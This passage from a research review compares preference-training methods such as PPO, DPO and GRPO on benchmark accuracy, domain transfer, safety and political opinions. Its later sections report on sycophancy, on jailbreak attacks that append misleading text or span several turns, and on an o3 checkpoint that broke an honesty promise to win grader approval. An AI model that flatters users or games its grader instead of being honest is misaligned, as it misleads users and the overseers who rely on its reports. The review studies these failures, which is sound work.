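Better reward models did little to improve the overall performance of the policies trained with them. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from choosing the best of 16 responses, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But PPO's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 53 to 58 percent. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

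An explicit reward model lets developers train on prompts that have no labeled responses. With the larger reward models and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 percent to as high as 62. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Unlabeled prompts can also lower performance with a large reward model. When Ivison and colleagues added math and coding prompts to the PPO training of a Llama 3 8B model, its overall average was 58.9, compared with 65.8 without them.

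### Rankings that change with model size

Both of those studies used models from the Llama 2 generation. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and ran every method in the same software. It compared supervised fine-tuning, four direct methods and three versions of GRPO. One of the direct methods, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. The models trained on GSM8K problems, with preference pairs they generated themselves. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test problems and includes the best version of GRPO.

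| Method | 0.5 billion parameters (%) | 1.5 billion (%) | 3 billion (%) | 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not reported | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

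SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at the largest. One version of GRPO led at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points ahead of DPO, but the other two versions reached only 39.6 and 5.2 percent. Li didn't run reinforcement learning on the two larger models, so the reversal was seen only among offline methods, and the study doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

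Much of the reversal comes from formatting. The strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form, which is why the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7 percent. A more lenient method that looks for the answer elsewhere in the text gave the same model 62.9 percent. At 7 billion parameters, lenient scoring lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

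Yuan had the same problem with DPO on company filings. At an intermediate checkpoint, field extraction accuracy was 61.6 percent under strict matching and 98.8 percent when the scorer accepted "1" in place of "Item 1".

The 7-billion-parameter ranking is also based on few repeated runs. Li found that a bug had made supposedly different runs of the offline methods process the data in the same order. After fixing it, Li repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

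### Why no variant reliably beat plain DPO

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 alternative losses in models with 1.5 billion parameters, running each five times. If all 19 were as good as DPO, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.26 percent.

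ORPO, the best alternative to DPO, averaged 53.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 49.8 percent for DPO. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, which is significant by the usual threshold but not after correcting for multiple comparisons. After that correction, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

This result is a good reason to distrust small gains from a new loss when a paper reports only one run, but it doesn't show that losses such as ORPO and DPO perform the same. Li used each method's default settings and five runs per method. ORPO's lead was about 2.5 times the typical variation between runs and still didn't pass the test, so a comparison with this few runs could easily miss a useful improvement.

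Differences between methods nearly disappeared outside the training task, GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods that Li tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored within 0.54 points of one another, although their GSM8K scores differed by up to 19.3 points. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models scored within 0.47 points of one another and close to the starting model. Training on GSM8K didn't transfer under any method, so there was little generalization to compare.

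### Preferences in new domains

Preference training does transfer in summarization. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. PPO and GRPO used an explicit reward model trained on the same Reddit preferences. A language model compared each summary with a reference summary. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

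| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit (%) | Win rate on news (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

The three preference methods scored almost the same on news, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the drops in score from Reddit to news that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain. DPO's drop is large because it did so much better on Reddit, and PPO's is negative because training made its Reddit summaries worse. A developer who wanted good summaries of both Reddit posts and news would choose DPO, but would have little reason to prefer any of the three for news alone.

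The safety results are mixed. The preference data concerned cybercrime, and the test prompts concerned violence and physical harm. An automatic moderation system checked the responses. With OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of prompt, DPO produced acceptable responses to 82.7 percent of the cybercrime prompts and 65.7 percent of the violence prompts, compared with 45.0 and 42.5 percent for GRPO. PPO's scores of 36.6 and 49.5 percent were close to those of the untrained model, so PPO may have failed to learn.

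DPO made an already safe model less safe. Supervised training on a stronger model's responses to the violence prompts gave OLMo safety scores of 99.8 percent on cybercrime and 95.6 percent on violence. Adding DPO with preference pairs from the same source reduced these scores to 74.5 and 63.1 percent, while adding GRPO barely changed them. KTO and ORPO, which also skip the reward model, preserved the scores, so leaving out the reward model doesn't explain the drop under DPO.

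Data mattered more than the method, as in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. When the stronger model supplied preferred summaries of news articles, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1 to 78.5 percent and GRPO's from 58.8 to 80.2 percent. Supervised training on those summaries did better than either, at 83.4 percent. The summaries also became more alike. About 10 percent followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 percent of human summaries.

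General judges can miss a model's failure to adapt to a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers from an engineering forum and tested it on cooking questions. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model wrote about fat, smoke and fire. A general judge gave the model a win rate of 61.5 percent, but a judge instructed to look for culinary expertise gave it 57.6 percent.

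### The update rule with the same reward models

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, a model that generates images one token at a time. Both methods used the same reward models to score images. For DPO, Janus-Pro generated a small set of images for each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. GRPO trained on new groups of four images. The methods therefore differed in both the update rule and the use of fresh samples. Because both relied on reward models, the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers leave the reward model out.

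On detailed prompts like those used in training, DPO scored an average of 11.53 percent higher than GRPO, or about 5 points on the benchmark's scale. The starting model scored 38.6, GRPO about 50 and DPO about 55. On short, standardized prompts from a different benchmark, GRPO did better, but by an average of only 1.14 percent. The starting model scored 78.0 on that benchmark. GRPO stayed above that score with all four reward models tested, while DPO fell slightly below it with two of them.

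The choice of reward model affected DPO's scores on the unfamiliar prompts more than GRPO's, though both methods generalized best with UnifiedReward. Tong and colleagues also found that iterative DPO, despite training on new samples each round, eventually got worse on unfamiliar prompts while it kept improving on familiar ones.

### Opinions on political and moral questions

Skill benchmarks reveal little about a model's broader dispositions, such as the opinions it expresses or how readily it gives in to a user. The closest matched comparison of these dispositions is *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference data. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

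Supervised fine-tuning largely determined these opinions. Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed them less, because the two responses in a pair usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. However, on climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, but by only 0.01 with DPO.

Bhatia and colleagues then created about 9,500 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed response. When the preferred response was always the supportive one, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. When they reversed the labels, PPO again barely changed the model's opinions, and DPO moved them only part of the way toward opposition.

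This resembles the Chatbot Arena result, in which DPO also learned more of the preferences in the data. Whether that is a fault depends on the data, because PPO's stability protects a model from bad preferences but also stops it from learning good ones. That stability also depends on the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference model, although under DPO's objective it should allow the model to move further away.

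### Sycophancy

In three language models, most sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage researchers often blame for it. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested checkpoints from each training stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92 percent as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

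All three families used direct methods in that stage, so the study can't show whether an explicit reward model would have made the models more or less sycophantic. In OLMo 3, the largest increase came later. It agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6 percent of the time before DPO, 81.8 percent after DPO, and 93.5 percent after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers.

These small increases are hard to reconcile with the much larger rise after DPO that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found in OLMo 3. The tests differ, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings are mixed partly because of how sycophancy is measured. When a user objects, a model may change its answer because it gives the user's claim a lot of weight or because it was already unsure. Later training stages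 change how sure a model is of its answers much more than how much weight it gives the user's claim.

The source of the responses may explain the increase under DPO more specifically. The paper on neutral data compared 15 DPO-trained models that differed in which language models wrote their preferred and dispreferred training responses. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred responses was relative to the other writer, the more sycophantic the trained model became. An explicit reward model could learn the same difference from these pairs, but the experiment didn't include one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that in RLHF, it is also often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction strengthens sycophancy.

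### Refusals and reward-seeking

No published study appears to compare how well RLHF and a direct method, trained on the same preferences, teach a model to refuse harmful requests under unfamiliar attacks. Studies of direct methods alone show that refusals generalize unevenly. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), attacks succeeded less often as the amount of DPO training data grew. The benefit varied much more between attack styles than between harmful topics, and adding data helped more than adding variety.

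*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compares several alignment methods and finds strong transfer to attacks that append a misleading string of text to a request. All the methods brought only marginal gains against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Neither these results nor the collapse in refusal rates that Razin and colleagues caused with DPO shows how a policy trained against a reward model would have done.

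Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue its grader's approval instead of what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to complete a coding task. A late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

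The growing difference is evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues didn't train any model with a direct method. Offline DPO might encourage reward-seeking less, because nothing grades the model's own responses during training. Online DPO does grade them, so the risk may depend more on whether the model's own responses are graded than on whether the reward is explicit. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility.
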